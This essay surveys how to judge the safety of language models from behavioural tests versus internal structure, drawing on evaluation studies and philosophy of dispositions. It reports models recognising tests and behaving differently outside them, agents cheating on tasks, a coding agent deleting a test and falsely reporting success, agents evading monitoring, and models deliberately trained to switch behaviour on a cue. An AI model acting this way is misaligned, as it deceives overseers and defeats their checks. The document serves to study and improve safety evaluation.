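# Judging the safety of aligned AI models from their internal structure as well as their behaviour

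## Two ways to judge whether a model is safe

Developers train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. To check whether the training worked, they mostly use behavioural evaluation, which judges a model by its outputs and actions on a chosen set of prompts or simulated situations. They send the model requests and count the failures. Researchers have also begun to use structural evaluation, which judges a model by measurements of its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), its weights (the settings that produce those numbers) or its mechanisms. The two methods can give conflicting results for the same model, and it isn't obvious which result an evaluator should then trust.

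An experiment with two small models shows how the two ways of judging safety can come to disagree. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, an open model. They trained the first on 1,000 safe responses to a set of prompts. They trained the second on 1,000 harmful responses before giving it the same safety training. On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the first copy complied 0.2% of the time and the second never did, averaged over three training runs. An evaluator who saw only those answers would pass both copies and, if anything, prefer the one that had been trained on harmful responses.

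Yang and colleagues then trained both copies on the same 200 harmful examples. The clean copy now complied with 33% of the requests and the other with 45%. The gap had closed by 800 examples, so a copy's history affected how quickly it lost its safety training more than how often it complied in the end. In the seven-billion-parameter version, the gap at 200 examples was only four percentage points, less than the variation between training runs.

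Before any of this retraining, they also used a "lens" to translate each copy's internal state, partway through its computation, into a ranked list of words. They counted how many of the top twenty words named a harmful goal or a means to one. For example, one copy's list contained "phishing" while it was refusing a request. The copies with the harmful history had more such words on average at all three model sizes. But the difference was small, about a tenth of a word per list in the four-billion-parameter model, and an evaluator ordinarily has only one model, without a second copy to compare it with.

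An evaluator can tell from each copy's answers that it refuses these 320 requests. The lens shows that some words about harm are easier or harder to read off its internal state, and the retraining shows how soon it breaks under one kind of pressure. But the evaluator wants to know the model's disposition, which is what it would do across a range of conditions, including untested ones.

### What each kind of evaluation looks at

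Behavioural evaluation comes in roughly three forms. A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts with a scoring rule. Red-teaming is a search, by people or by other models, for prompts that make the model misbehave. In a simulated situation, evaluators give the model a staged task and observe what it does. The 2026 benchmark *Pressure Reveals Character* tested 24 leading models in 904 such situations, with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and pressure that builds over several turns.

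*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a behavioural alignment test as a finite procedure whose outcome depends only on observable behaviour. This definition covers both benchmarks and red-teaming. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability research, writes a model as a function $f_\theta$ from inputs to outputs, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. A behavioural evaluator sees the pairs $(x, f_\theta(x))$ for each input $x$ in a finite test set, while a structural evaluator can also see $\theta$ and every intermediate value between $x$ and the output.

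That requires access, which outside evaluators often lack. Evaluators also have to decide whether to change the model. A static audit observes outputs or activations without changing the model, while an interventional audit changes activations or weights and measures the effect. Yang and colleagues did a static audit when they read words through the lens and an interventional one when they retrained the model on harmful examples. The retraining also shows that behavioural and structural evidence are not perfectly separate, because they altered the weights but measured the effect in the model's answers.

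### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Training adjusts the model's weights, typically billions of numbers, which then stay fixed while the model answers. For each text, the model computes a new set of numbers called activations. It does this in a series of layers, each of which produces a long vector of activations for every token.

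In the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, the layers communicate through a running total called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part (Attn) mostly moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, mostly transforms the information at one token. The term $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each part contributed to the result.

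Many properties of a text seem to correspond to a direction, a line through activation space along which the property varies. If $\phi$ is the direction for harmfulness, then the projection $\phi^\top h$ roughly measures how strongly the activation $h$ represents harmfulness. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts but not others. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, trained to detect a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

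Steering goes further: the researcher adds a multiple of $\phi$ to the activations, or removes $\phi$ from them, to see whether the behaviour changes. If adding a supposed refusal direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, the direction has some causal effect on refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that it may not be the only such direction, or capture everything about how the model represents refusal.

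Probes and steering vectors need someone to name the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders try to do without that. They are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a very large learned dictionary, and training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $z$ lists how strongly each entry is active and $D$ turns that list back into an activation. The left-hand term penalises a bad reconstruction, while the right-hand term penalises using many entries at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and try to give it a name. The reason for going to this trouble is that single neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated concepts, perhaps because models pack in more concepts than they have dimensions, though that explanation is still a hypothesis.

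Safety training is further training applied to a model that can already write fluently. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good responses, including refusals, and adjust the weights to make those responses more likely. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. An "aligned" model is one that has been through safety training, whether or not the training worked. Both Qwen copies were aligned in this sense.

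### Three things called structure

Researchers who evaluate a model's "structure" may mean the geometry of its activations, its mechanisms, or the shape of the loss around its weights. A finding about one of these doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

Geometry concerns where activations lie. An evaluator could record the activations at one layer for several hundred harmful requests and several hundred harmless ones. Each request becomes a point in a space with perhaps thousands of dimensions, and the evaluator can measure how far apart the two groups are and along which directions they differ. Disguised harmful requests might land among the harmless ones, which in principle would expose a blind spot before any test prompt revealed it.

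A model's internal geometry can change while its behaviour stays the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) demonstrates this for simple linear networks, where the mathematics is exact. The weights of these networks can be varied continuously in ways that change the hidden representations but not the output. A geometric difference between two models therefore doesn't by itself show that they behave differently, although the networks in the paper do differ in how sensitive they are to noise.

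A model's mechanisms are the internal processes that produce its output. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subset of the model's components and the paths along which information flows between them. Two models might refuse every request on a benchmark where all the requests contain alarming words, one because it has worked out that the request would hurt someone, the other because of the words. Their scores would be identical, but researchers could in principle distinguish the models by examining their circuits, and use the difference to predict how each would respond to politely worded requests. Current methods can't yet do this for complicated behaviour, because most of them explain how a model produces a single token, and a plan or a deception usually unfolds over many.

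The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, can be pictured as a landscape in which every possible setting of the weights has a height and a trained model sits somewhere low. The steeper the ground around the model, the more a small change to its weights increases the loss. For a safety evaluator, the relevant loss is error on safe behaviour, and its shape could in principle show how easily further training or tampering would undo the model's refusals of harmful requests.

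A toy example from Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrates the idea of a neighbourhood. It uses networks that compute $y = |x|$ for inputs between −1 and 1. A network built by hand around the function's symmetry stays correct outside that range, and changing one of its weights changes the slope on both sides together. Most networks that learn the function by ordinary training go wrong outside the range, and small changes to their weights break the symmetry. When Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained both kinds on the positive half of the range, the hand-built networks preserved far more of the function on the negative half, though too large a jump in the slope could still break this protection.

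*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, pixel for pixel. One came from a website where people bred images by picking the ones they liked, and the other learned the finished picture through ordinary training. Their internal structures are very different. Changing one weight in the bred network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, whereas similar changes in the trained network tend to garble the image.

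Whether the trained network is worse in some hidden way depends on whether anyone later changes its weights. The picture is the network's output for every input it will ever receive, so as long as the weights stay fixed, the two networks have exactly the same dispositions, and no internal measurement could show otherwise. Language models are different because tests cover only a tiny fraction of their possible inputs. Two models can match on every prompt anyone has tried and still respond differently to the next one. They can also diverge under retraining, as the Qwen copies did.

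### Representing harm, being able to do it, being disposed to do it

If someone asks an assistant which cleaning products they should never mix, a good answer warns that certain combinations give off poisonous gas. The model has to represent that harm to warn about it, so a probe for "poisonous" should activate. A model that didn't represent the concept at all would be more dangerous to ask, because it couldn't give the warning.

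Whether the model is able to do harm is a separate matter. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) roughly defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. For example, a model that has learned the warning from many product labels might still be unable to give someone effective help in poisoning another person, even if it tried.

Another question is whether the model would try. The same user might mention a quarrel with a neighbour, claim to be writing a novel, or come back to the subject after forty friendly messages. The model's disposition is the whole pattern of what it would do in these and similar cases. Evaluation researchers mostly use the term "propensity", meaning a behavioural tendency. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, illustrates the difference between propensity and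 capability with a system that can write malicious code but consistently doesn't unless someone specifically asks for it.

These properties can vary separately in practice as well as in principle. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general ability, measured by a popular ranking based on users' votes, with how safely they behaved when they had the chance to use dangerous tools. The correlation was about 0.10, close to zero. General ability is a crude measure of the ability to do a particular harm, so this result is better evidence that competence doesn't automatically bring safety than that the two are unrelated.

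Structural evaluation needs to distinguish what a model represents from what it can do and what it would do, because representation is the easiest of the three to measure from the inside and is easily mistaken for evidence of the other two. Yang and colleagues are more careful than most. They separate words that express recognition of a hazard from words that name harmful goals or means, and count only the latter. Even so, a model that refuses to write a phishing email has presumably had to process the idea of phishing. Finding the word inside the model shows that the concept is available to it, but not how good a phishing email it could write or whether it would ever write one.

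### Replacement or supplement

The strong thesis about structural evaluation is that internal evidence could replace behavioural tests. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network's internal parts compute its outputs. A review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), lists successful prediction of behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", as one mark of understanding a model. An evaluator who could predict behaviour that well would hardly need to run the tests. Tests also seem poorly suited to settling some questions, because failing to elicit a dangerous capability doesn't prove that it is absent, and a model may behave differently when it picks up signs that it is being tested.

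The weak thesis, which is the more common position, is that internal evidence could supplement behavioural tests by catching some failures they miss or by showing evaluators where to look. Barez and colleagues describe mechanistic methods as a complement to less demanding ones, mainly because mechanistic methods take more computing and more of researchers' time, but they also think such methods are needed to verify that a capability is absent. Grey and Segerie also want both kinds of evidence.

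Some objections to the strong thesis may apply only for now. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* holds that practically all useful safety assessments are currently behavioural, because understanding of model internals isn't yet good enough for rigorous evaluation. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* raises a difficulty that better tools might not remove. To convince people, internal evidence of bad intentions has to rest at least partly on behaviour, meaning that what an evaluator reads inside the model should also predict what the model does. A defender of the strong thesis might reply that behavioural tests are needed only to calibrate the tools for reading model internals, which could then work alone. That reply depends on the calibration holding for new models and new situations, which is much of what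 is in dispute.

The weak thesis isn't true by default either. Internal measurements take money and effort that could go into more test prompts, so a measurement is worth making only if it improves predictions of what the model will do by more than those extra prompts would.

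## What tests of behaviour can and cannot establish

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 3,000 harmful requests and the model refuses every one. It could still fail occasionally, because rare failures often don't turn up in a sample of that size. If each request is an independent trial with the same probability $p$ of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of $p$ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value left is

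$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A failure rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

The Qwen copy with the harmful history refused all 320 HarmBench requests, but by the same formula its true failure rate on similar requests could be as high as 0.9%. The result is therefore little evidence that it was safer than the other copy, which complied 0.2% of the time.

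The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is not true of most test sets. If an evaluator writes 30 requests and produces 100 variations of each, the 3,000 trials aren't independent, because a model that refuses one variation of a request will probably refuse the others. The bound covers only the kind of request that the evaluator sampled, but people who want a harmful answer try different wordings until one works, and may then post it online for others to use. Red-teamers imitate this by searching for failures, but a search that finds none doesn't establish the failure rate in ordinary use.

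A failed test is much easier to interpret than a passed one. If the model gives someone working instructions for a weapon in one test, the evaluator knows that it can do so, even if it refuses in every other test.

### Models that the same tests cannot tell apart

A model's use can differ from its testing in a way that more tests of the same kind won't reveal. Santos-Grueiro (2026) works out the consequences formally in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. An evaluation regime $E$ is a fixed way of testing, such as a particular benchmark or red-teaming campaign. It lets the evaluator observe a finite set of histories $\mathcal{H}_E$, where a history is a sequence of inputs and responses. The set of all possible histories, $\mathcal{H}$, is far larger.

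The model, too, may be able to observe signals that correlate with the regime, such as the format of the prompts or a standard safety preamble. Santos-Grueiro writes $Z(E)$ for any such signal and calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on the signal. This definition covers even a model that has only learned to be more careful with neatly formatted prompts and has no internal representation of the idea of a test. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes this fragility from a strategic switch between objectives, but the two look identical within the regime.

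Each hypothesis $d$ about the model's disposition gives a probability $\pi_d(a \mid h, z)$ for every response $a$, after any history $h$ and with any signal $z$. Two hypotheses are equivalent under $E$ if they assign the same probability to every record the tests could produce. The hypotheses equivalent to the true one form its indistinguishability set. One member might describe a model that refuses harmful requests everywhere, and another a model that refuses them only when it sees the safety preamble.

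The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set $\mathcal{H}_E$.
- The possible hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on the signal.
- At least two of them, $d$ and $d'$, agree on every history in $\mathcal{H}_E$ and diverge somewhere outside it.

Under these assumptions, no test within the regime can determine which of $d$ and $d'$ is true. The proof writes out the probability of a test history:

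$$P_d(h) = \int P(z \mid E) \prod_i P(o_i \mid h_{i-1})\, \pi_d(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, o_i, z)\, dz$$

Here $o_i$ is the evaluator's $i$-th input, $a_i$ is the model's response and $h_{i-1}$ is everything before them. The signal's distribution and the evaluator's choice of inputs are the same under both hypotheses. The model's responses are also the same, because $d$ and $d'$ agree for every history and signal that can occur in testing. Every record therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and no rule for interpreting the records can do better than guessing.

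Suppose that before testing, an evaluator thinks a model is twenty times as likely to be robustly safe as to be safe only under test. After the model passes a million tests, the odds are still twenty to one, because either kind of model would pass them all. The passes are, however, strong evidence that the model doesn't misbehave everywhere.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the possible damage with two simulated agents that have to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge over the lava in the test layouts, but only half the time in "deployment". One agent avoids the lava regardless. The other takes the safe path where it finds many guardrails and a risky shortcut where it doesn't. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48%. Applying ordinary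 sampling statistics to the second agent's test record would have put its failure rate below about 0.015% with 95% confidence, but its deployment rate was more than 3,000 times that limit.

How far behaviour can diverge depends on how much the signal gives away. Let $R$ be the regime, either testing or real use with even odds, and let $Z$ be everything the model can observe. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

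where $V$ is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any kind of action. The mutual information $I(Z;R)$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about $R$. The inequality holds because the model can learn about the regime only through $Z$, so its actions can't carry more information about the regime than $Z$ does. If tests looked exactly like real use, both sides would be zero. But the bound loosens quickly. A cue that identified tests perfectly would carry 0.69 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural), and a cue carrying 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth as much, would still permit a difference of ten percentage points. This is only a ceiling, and a model may make no use of the cue at all.

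Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to switch between two rules on a cue. It followed the right rule on every unseen prompt when the cue had its original wording, but in 15.9% of cases when the cue was reworded.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately from its third assumption, because tests can't separate two hypotheses that agree on everything the tests can observe. This would be true even if the model had no signal to distinguish tests from real use. The signal matters because it allows a failure to be common in real use but never occur in a test. Without it, the usual remedy of testing enough prompts drawn at random from real use would eventually catch any common failure.

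The theorem is also conditional. It doesn't establish how often training produces a model that is safe only under test, and Santos-Grueiro explicitly doesn't infer deception from good behaviour. The Llama result shows that a small model can learn to switch its behaviour in this way, but not how often that happens, because the model was trained specifically to do so. The switch worked badly when the wording changed, so a varied set of tests might expose one like it. A more capable model might learn a switch that depends on the meaning of the cue, which would be harder to catch this way.

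The theorem may set too high a standard, since it seems enough for an evaluator to know that a model's disposition isn't dangerous, without knowing exactly which disposition it is. But when the indistinguishability set contains both safe and dangerous dispositions, behaviour within the regime can't show whether the model's disposition is safe. The evaluator then has to judge how probable the dangerous ones are, using evidence from outside the regime: how developers trained the model, how it behaves in other settings, or what goes on inside it.

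Santos-Grueiro favours looking inside. If the evaluator also records internal states $s$, two hypotheses that produce identical test behaviour become distinguishable whenever

$$P(s \mid h, z, d) \ne P(s \mid h, z, d')$$

for some of the tested histories. Nothing guarantees that the states will differ. If a switch has its effect only when the signal is absent, the activations during testing might be nearly the same under both hypotheses, and researchers have deliberately built models that pass static audits. If the activations do differ, the evaluator still has to know which pattern goes with the dangerous disposition. A difference could also be harmless, as with the linear networks whose internal representations can change without any change in output.

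Examining the weights is in principle more promising than testing behaviour. If two models with the same architecture would respond differently to some input, their weights must differ, even if no test reveals the difference. But it is hard to read a disposition from the weights, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current interpretability tools can provide robust guarantees.

### How often models recognise tests

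Evaluation awareness, a model's sensitivity to signs that someone is testing it, has become common in leading models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

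Besides tests, the institute is also interested in monitorability, the extent to which monitors can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report published with those findings, tracked the properties that monitoring depends on. Many of them were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

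In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities, and concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. One threat they identified is evaluation gaming, in which a model recognises an evaluation and changes its behaviour accordingly. In a summary of the paper, Taylor describes this as "already threatening to undermine the validity of some alignment audits".

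*Loss of Oversight* also describes pressure on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text that many models produce before they answer. Evaluators often learn from this text that a model suspects it is being tested. If models wrote down less of their reasoning, the measured rate of suspicion could fall without the models becoming worse at recognising tests.

Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

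These rates depend a lot on what the researchers count. A model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic used a more demanding criterion in its assessment of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic counted the audit transcripts in which test awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice, judging partly from readings of the model's internal state. The share was 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Anthropic models.

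The rate at which a model suspects it is being tested is also hard to interpret when measured only in tests. If a model suspects a test in 96% of tests and in 96% of real conversations, its suspicion carries no information about which of the two it is in, so by Santos-Grueiro's bound the suspicion alone couldn't make it behave differently in them. The theorem becomes a practical worry when a model suspects a test much more often in tests than in real use, or picks up some other cue that separates them.

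Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but they may never remove every cue, because a test mustn't cause real harm. A sufficiently capable model that was able to empty thousands of real bank accounts might infer that nobody would give it that power merely as a test. Such a model could pass every test without recognising each one, if it misbehaved only in the few situations it recognised couldn't be tests.

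### Recognising a test and acting on it

cheema separates evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, from evaluation invariance, the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. A model can be highly aware and also invariant, in which case its test results would still be a fair guide to its behaviour in use. To find out whether a model is invariant, researchers have to change what it believes about its situation while keeping the task the same.

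Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, came close to running that experiment at OpenAI. They studied six models working as agents on long tasks, where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six had lower success rates in safety tests than on comparable decisions in real use. An evaluator would expect the opposite from models that behave better when they think they are being tested. However, the real decisions may have been easier in ways the comparison missed.

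Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was for changed success rates substantially, and the correct objective and an incorrect one had opposite effects. The models with the largest gaps between tests and use also wrote down wrong guesses about the objective most often. These results suggest that a model's belief about what the evaluator wants matters more than its knowledge that it is being evaluated.

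The bare statement may have had only a small effect because the models already suspected a test, so it gave them little new information. To learn how the models behave without that suspicion, Hsu and Arnesen would have needed to convince them that the situation was real, which is much harder to do with words.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it.

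peralice did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and reports the comparison for a single environment. It may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's findings better than it first appears to. The added line mentions that the benchmark measures behaviour, which is a strong hint about the objective. A model that read it might infer that cheating was the thing under examination. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, where nothing marked the shortcut as bait. Its low rate on the obvious traps would have given an evaluator too favourable an impression.

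Tests can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in use. They made Hsu and Arnesen's six models look worse, and might have made Fable 5.2 look better. This is why cheema objects that Anthropic published a rate of evaluation awareness for Mythos 5.2 with little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. A reader who knows only that the rate is 43% can't tell whether to adjust the model's safety scores up or down, or by how much.

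### The case for behavioural evidence

Models harm people through their behaviour, so a behavioural test measures the outcome of interest, or at least a sample of it. An internal score needs a further argument to connect it to that outcome. A defender of behavioural evaluation can also point out that the theorem applies to a particular evaluation regime, which evaluators can change. *How we measure alignment* (2026), for instance, describes how OpenAI supplements fixed tests with adversarial audits and with monitoring during training and use.

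Evaluators can also build tests from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past conversations between users and an OpenAI model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would reply badly after release. Because the prompts came from a random sample of real use, the method partly meets the condition that the 3/n bound requires and most benchmarks violate.

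Williams and colleagues could check the forecasts, which evaluators rarely get to do. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%) where the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in the simulation as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

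The method has limits. For GPT-5.4, a forecast that assumed no change from the previous model did about as well overall, because many of the rates hadn't moved much. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that the researchers had found in an earlier model. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of that error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They also set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about three cases in 100,000, so the method could still miss a rarer and more serious failure. The main study also left out business customers and coding agents, where a model can often do more damage than in a chat.

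Researchers can instead study coding agents after release, which shows how they behave outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in around 2%, and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in a similar share. One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Users had already received the false report by the time researchers found it, so this approach is unsuitable for failures that must not happen even once.

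There is also some evidence that behaviour on one test carries over to others. *Pressure Reveals Character* scored its 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as honesty under social pressure and acceptance of correction. Human raters gave a sample of its scenarios 4.1 out of 5 for overall realism, though scenarios that seem realistic to people might still contain cues that a model picks up. Another model graded the responses, and its grades correlated with human grades at 0.84.

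Petrova and Burden, who built the benchmark, then looked for a common pattern in the scores. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first combination accounted for 60.2% of the variation and the next for 7.8%. Of the 37 behaviours, 36 had positive weights in the first combination, and self-preservation had a weight slightly below zero. Models that did well on one behaviour therefore tended to do well on the rest, so an evaluator might use scores on tested behaviours to predict scores on untested ones.

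General capability may explain part of that pattern. Among the 19 models with a score on a standard capability index, the correlation between that score and the general alignment factor was 0.72, so the two share about half their variance. The correlation in *PropensityBench* was only about 0.10, so the relationship evidently depends on which behaviours and which measure of ability researchers choose. The common factor could also reflect developers' practices, since a developer that trains its models against deception probably trains them against manipulation too. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 models are few for an analysis of 37 behaviours.

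Even a well-supported common factor would describe differences between models, and wouldn't show that any one model behaves the same way in use as in tests. All 904 scenarios are tests, so a model that behaved better whenever it noticed it was being tested could score well on nearly every behaviour. Several such models in the sample would make the common factor look stronger.

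## When an internal measurement counts as evidence of a disposition

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model's activations on harmful requests lie far from its activations on harmless ones, and concludes that the model will keep refusing harmful requests after release. The evaluator has measured a distance and then assumed that it represents the concept of harmfulness, that this representation causes the model's refusals, and that the model will also refuse in untested conditions. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones are sound.

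The separation may be a measurement artifact. If the activations have more dimensions than there are requests, some direction will perfectly separate almost any two groups of them, even groups chosen at random. The separation therefore counts as evidence only if it also holds on requests that the evaluator didn't use to find it.

A separation between harmful and harmless requests that holds up may still represent something other than harmfulness. If the harmful requests contain more alarming words, or are shorter, the evaluator may have found a direction for alarming words or for length. Even a real representation of harmfulness needn't drive refusal. The model might use it to choose a tone or to write a more effective harmful answer, or might not use it at all. And if the representation does drive refusal on every tested request, another part of the network might still override it in a long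 role-play.

Small doubts about each step add up. An evaluator who was 80% confident of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, would be only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ confident of all four.

An internal score that predicted failures after release, across many models, would be useful even if nobody knew what it represented. But an evaluator who used it on a new model, perhaps one trained in a new way, would be relying on the correlation to hold there too. The best reason to expect that is an understanding of why it held before.

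### Fragile glasses and live wires

In philosophy, the usual example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass, which can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) explains why we can't define "fragile" as "would break if struck", and credits the refutation to the philosopher C.B. Martin. A live wire might have a circuit breaker that cuts the power as soon as anyone touches it. The wire is disposed to electrocute people, but it wouldn't electrocute anyone who touched it. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if it vanishes when tested.

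The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives other counterexamples. A glass in packing material stays fragile but won't break, so the packing "masks" its fragility. A styrofoam dish can "mimic" fragility if the noise of striking it brings someone who hates styrofoam to tear it apart.

Lewis's repair is to look for what underlies the disposition. A glass is disposed to break when struck if it has some intrinsic property $B$ such that, if someone struck it and it kept $B$ for long enough, the striking and $B$ would together cause it to break. Philosophers call $B$ the causal basis. *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick, 1999) describes the causal basis of a glass's fragility as the properties that help cause it to shatter. In a real glass, these are properties of its atoms and the bonds between them.

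Language models have similar complications. A filter that blocks harmful answers masks a model's disposition to give them, just as packing masks the fragility of the glass. A faulty test environment that deletes a file when the model only sends a command to read it makes a harmless model mimic a destructive one. A model that misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test resembles the wire with the circuit breaker, because in a test the harmful request comes with a cue that prevents the harmful response.

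The comparison with the wire is inexact because the breaker makes the wire dead, whereas a test leaves a model's weights unchanged. Whatever in the weights would produce the misbehaviour is still there during the test, even if the test prevents it from affecting the answers. This is probably the best philosophical argument for structural evaluation.

The evaluator still has to decide which object has the disposition. Lewis requires the causal basis of a disposition to be intrinsic to the object, so a glass protected by a sorcerer is as fragile as an identical unprotected glass. On that view, an evaluator assessing a model's dispositions should leave out the filter around it. *Unfinkable dispositions* notes that the traditional conception of a causal basis doesn't require it to be intrinsic. Someone deciding whether to deploy a whole product might reasonably include the filter, although anyone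 who steals the weights gets the model without it.

### Whether a direction can be a basis

Suppose researchers find a direction $\phi$ such that a model tends to refuse when the projection $\phi^\top h$ is high. The lasting basis of this disposition has to be in the weights, both those that produce a high value along $\phi$ when a request is harmful and those in later layers that turn the high value into a refusal. These weights are like the bonds in the glass, which exist even while the glass sits on the shelf. An activation exists only while the model processes text, so it is more like the tiny cracks that spread through the glass after the blow, a stage in the process that leads from stimulus to response.

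The later weights matter because the same value can have different effects in different contexts. Suppose the tendency to refuse is

$$r = g(c)\,\phi^\top h$$

where $g(c)$ depends on the context $c$, and the model refuses when $r$ is above 3. A harmful request might give $\phi^\top h = 5$ both in an ordinary chat and in a long role-play. If $g$ is 1 in the chat and 0.2 in the role-play, then $r$ is 5 in the chat and 1 in the role-play. The model refuses only in the chat, although a probe on $\phi$ gives the same reading both times.

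Lewis considers a glass with a property $B$ that causes breaking only in combination with another property, $B'$, which the glass lacks until someone strikes it. $B$ would then be part of the cause of the breaking, but the unstruck glass wouldn't be fragile. To exclude such cases, Lewis requires the basis to include every intrinsic property of the object that, together with the striking, causes the breaking. A direction doesn't meet that requirement by itself, because it is at most part of a basis whose other parts are spread through the network.

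Measuring part of a disposition's basis can still be useful. A material with weak bonds breaks only when struck, but engineers can predict breakage from facts about the material because they have theories that connect those facts with a range of blows. Evaluators have no comparable theory connecting a direction in a model's activations with the model's behaviour across a range of contexts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes fragility to irregular atomic structure in some objects and to weak bonding between molecules in others. An inspector who measured only bonding would miss some fragile objects. Similarly, two models might be disposed to deceive because of different mechanisms, so the absence of one known mechanism is limited evidence that a model is honest.

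### Four conditions for a lie detector

Lying is a good case for making these requirements precise, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't receive the winnings and might not care about them. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore propose examining the model's internal representations, and set four conditions that a representation should meet to be treated as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees.

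Readings of the representation should be mostly accurate about things the model can be expected to know. A lie detector should therefore work on simple factual replies where the evaluator is sure what the model knows. Accuracy is hard to check for disputed claims, such as the claim that people have free will, because people don't agree on how to label them.

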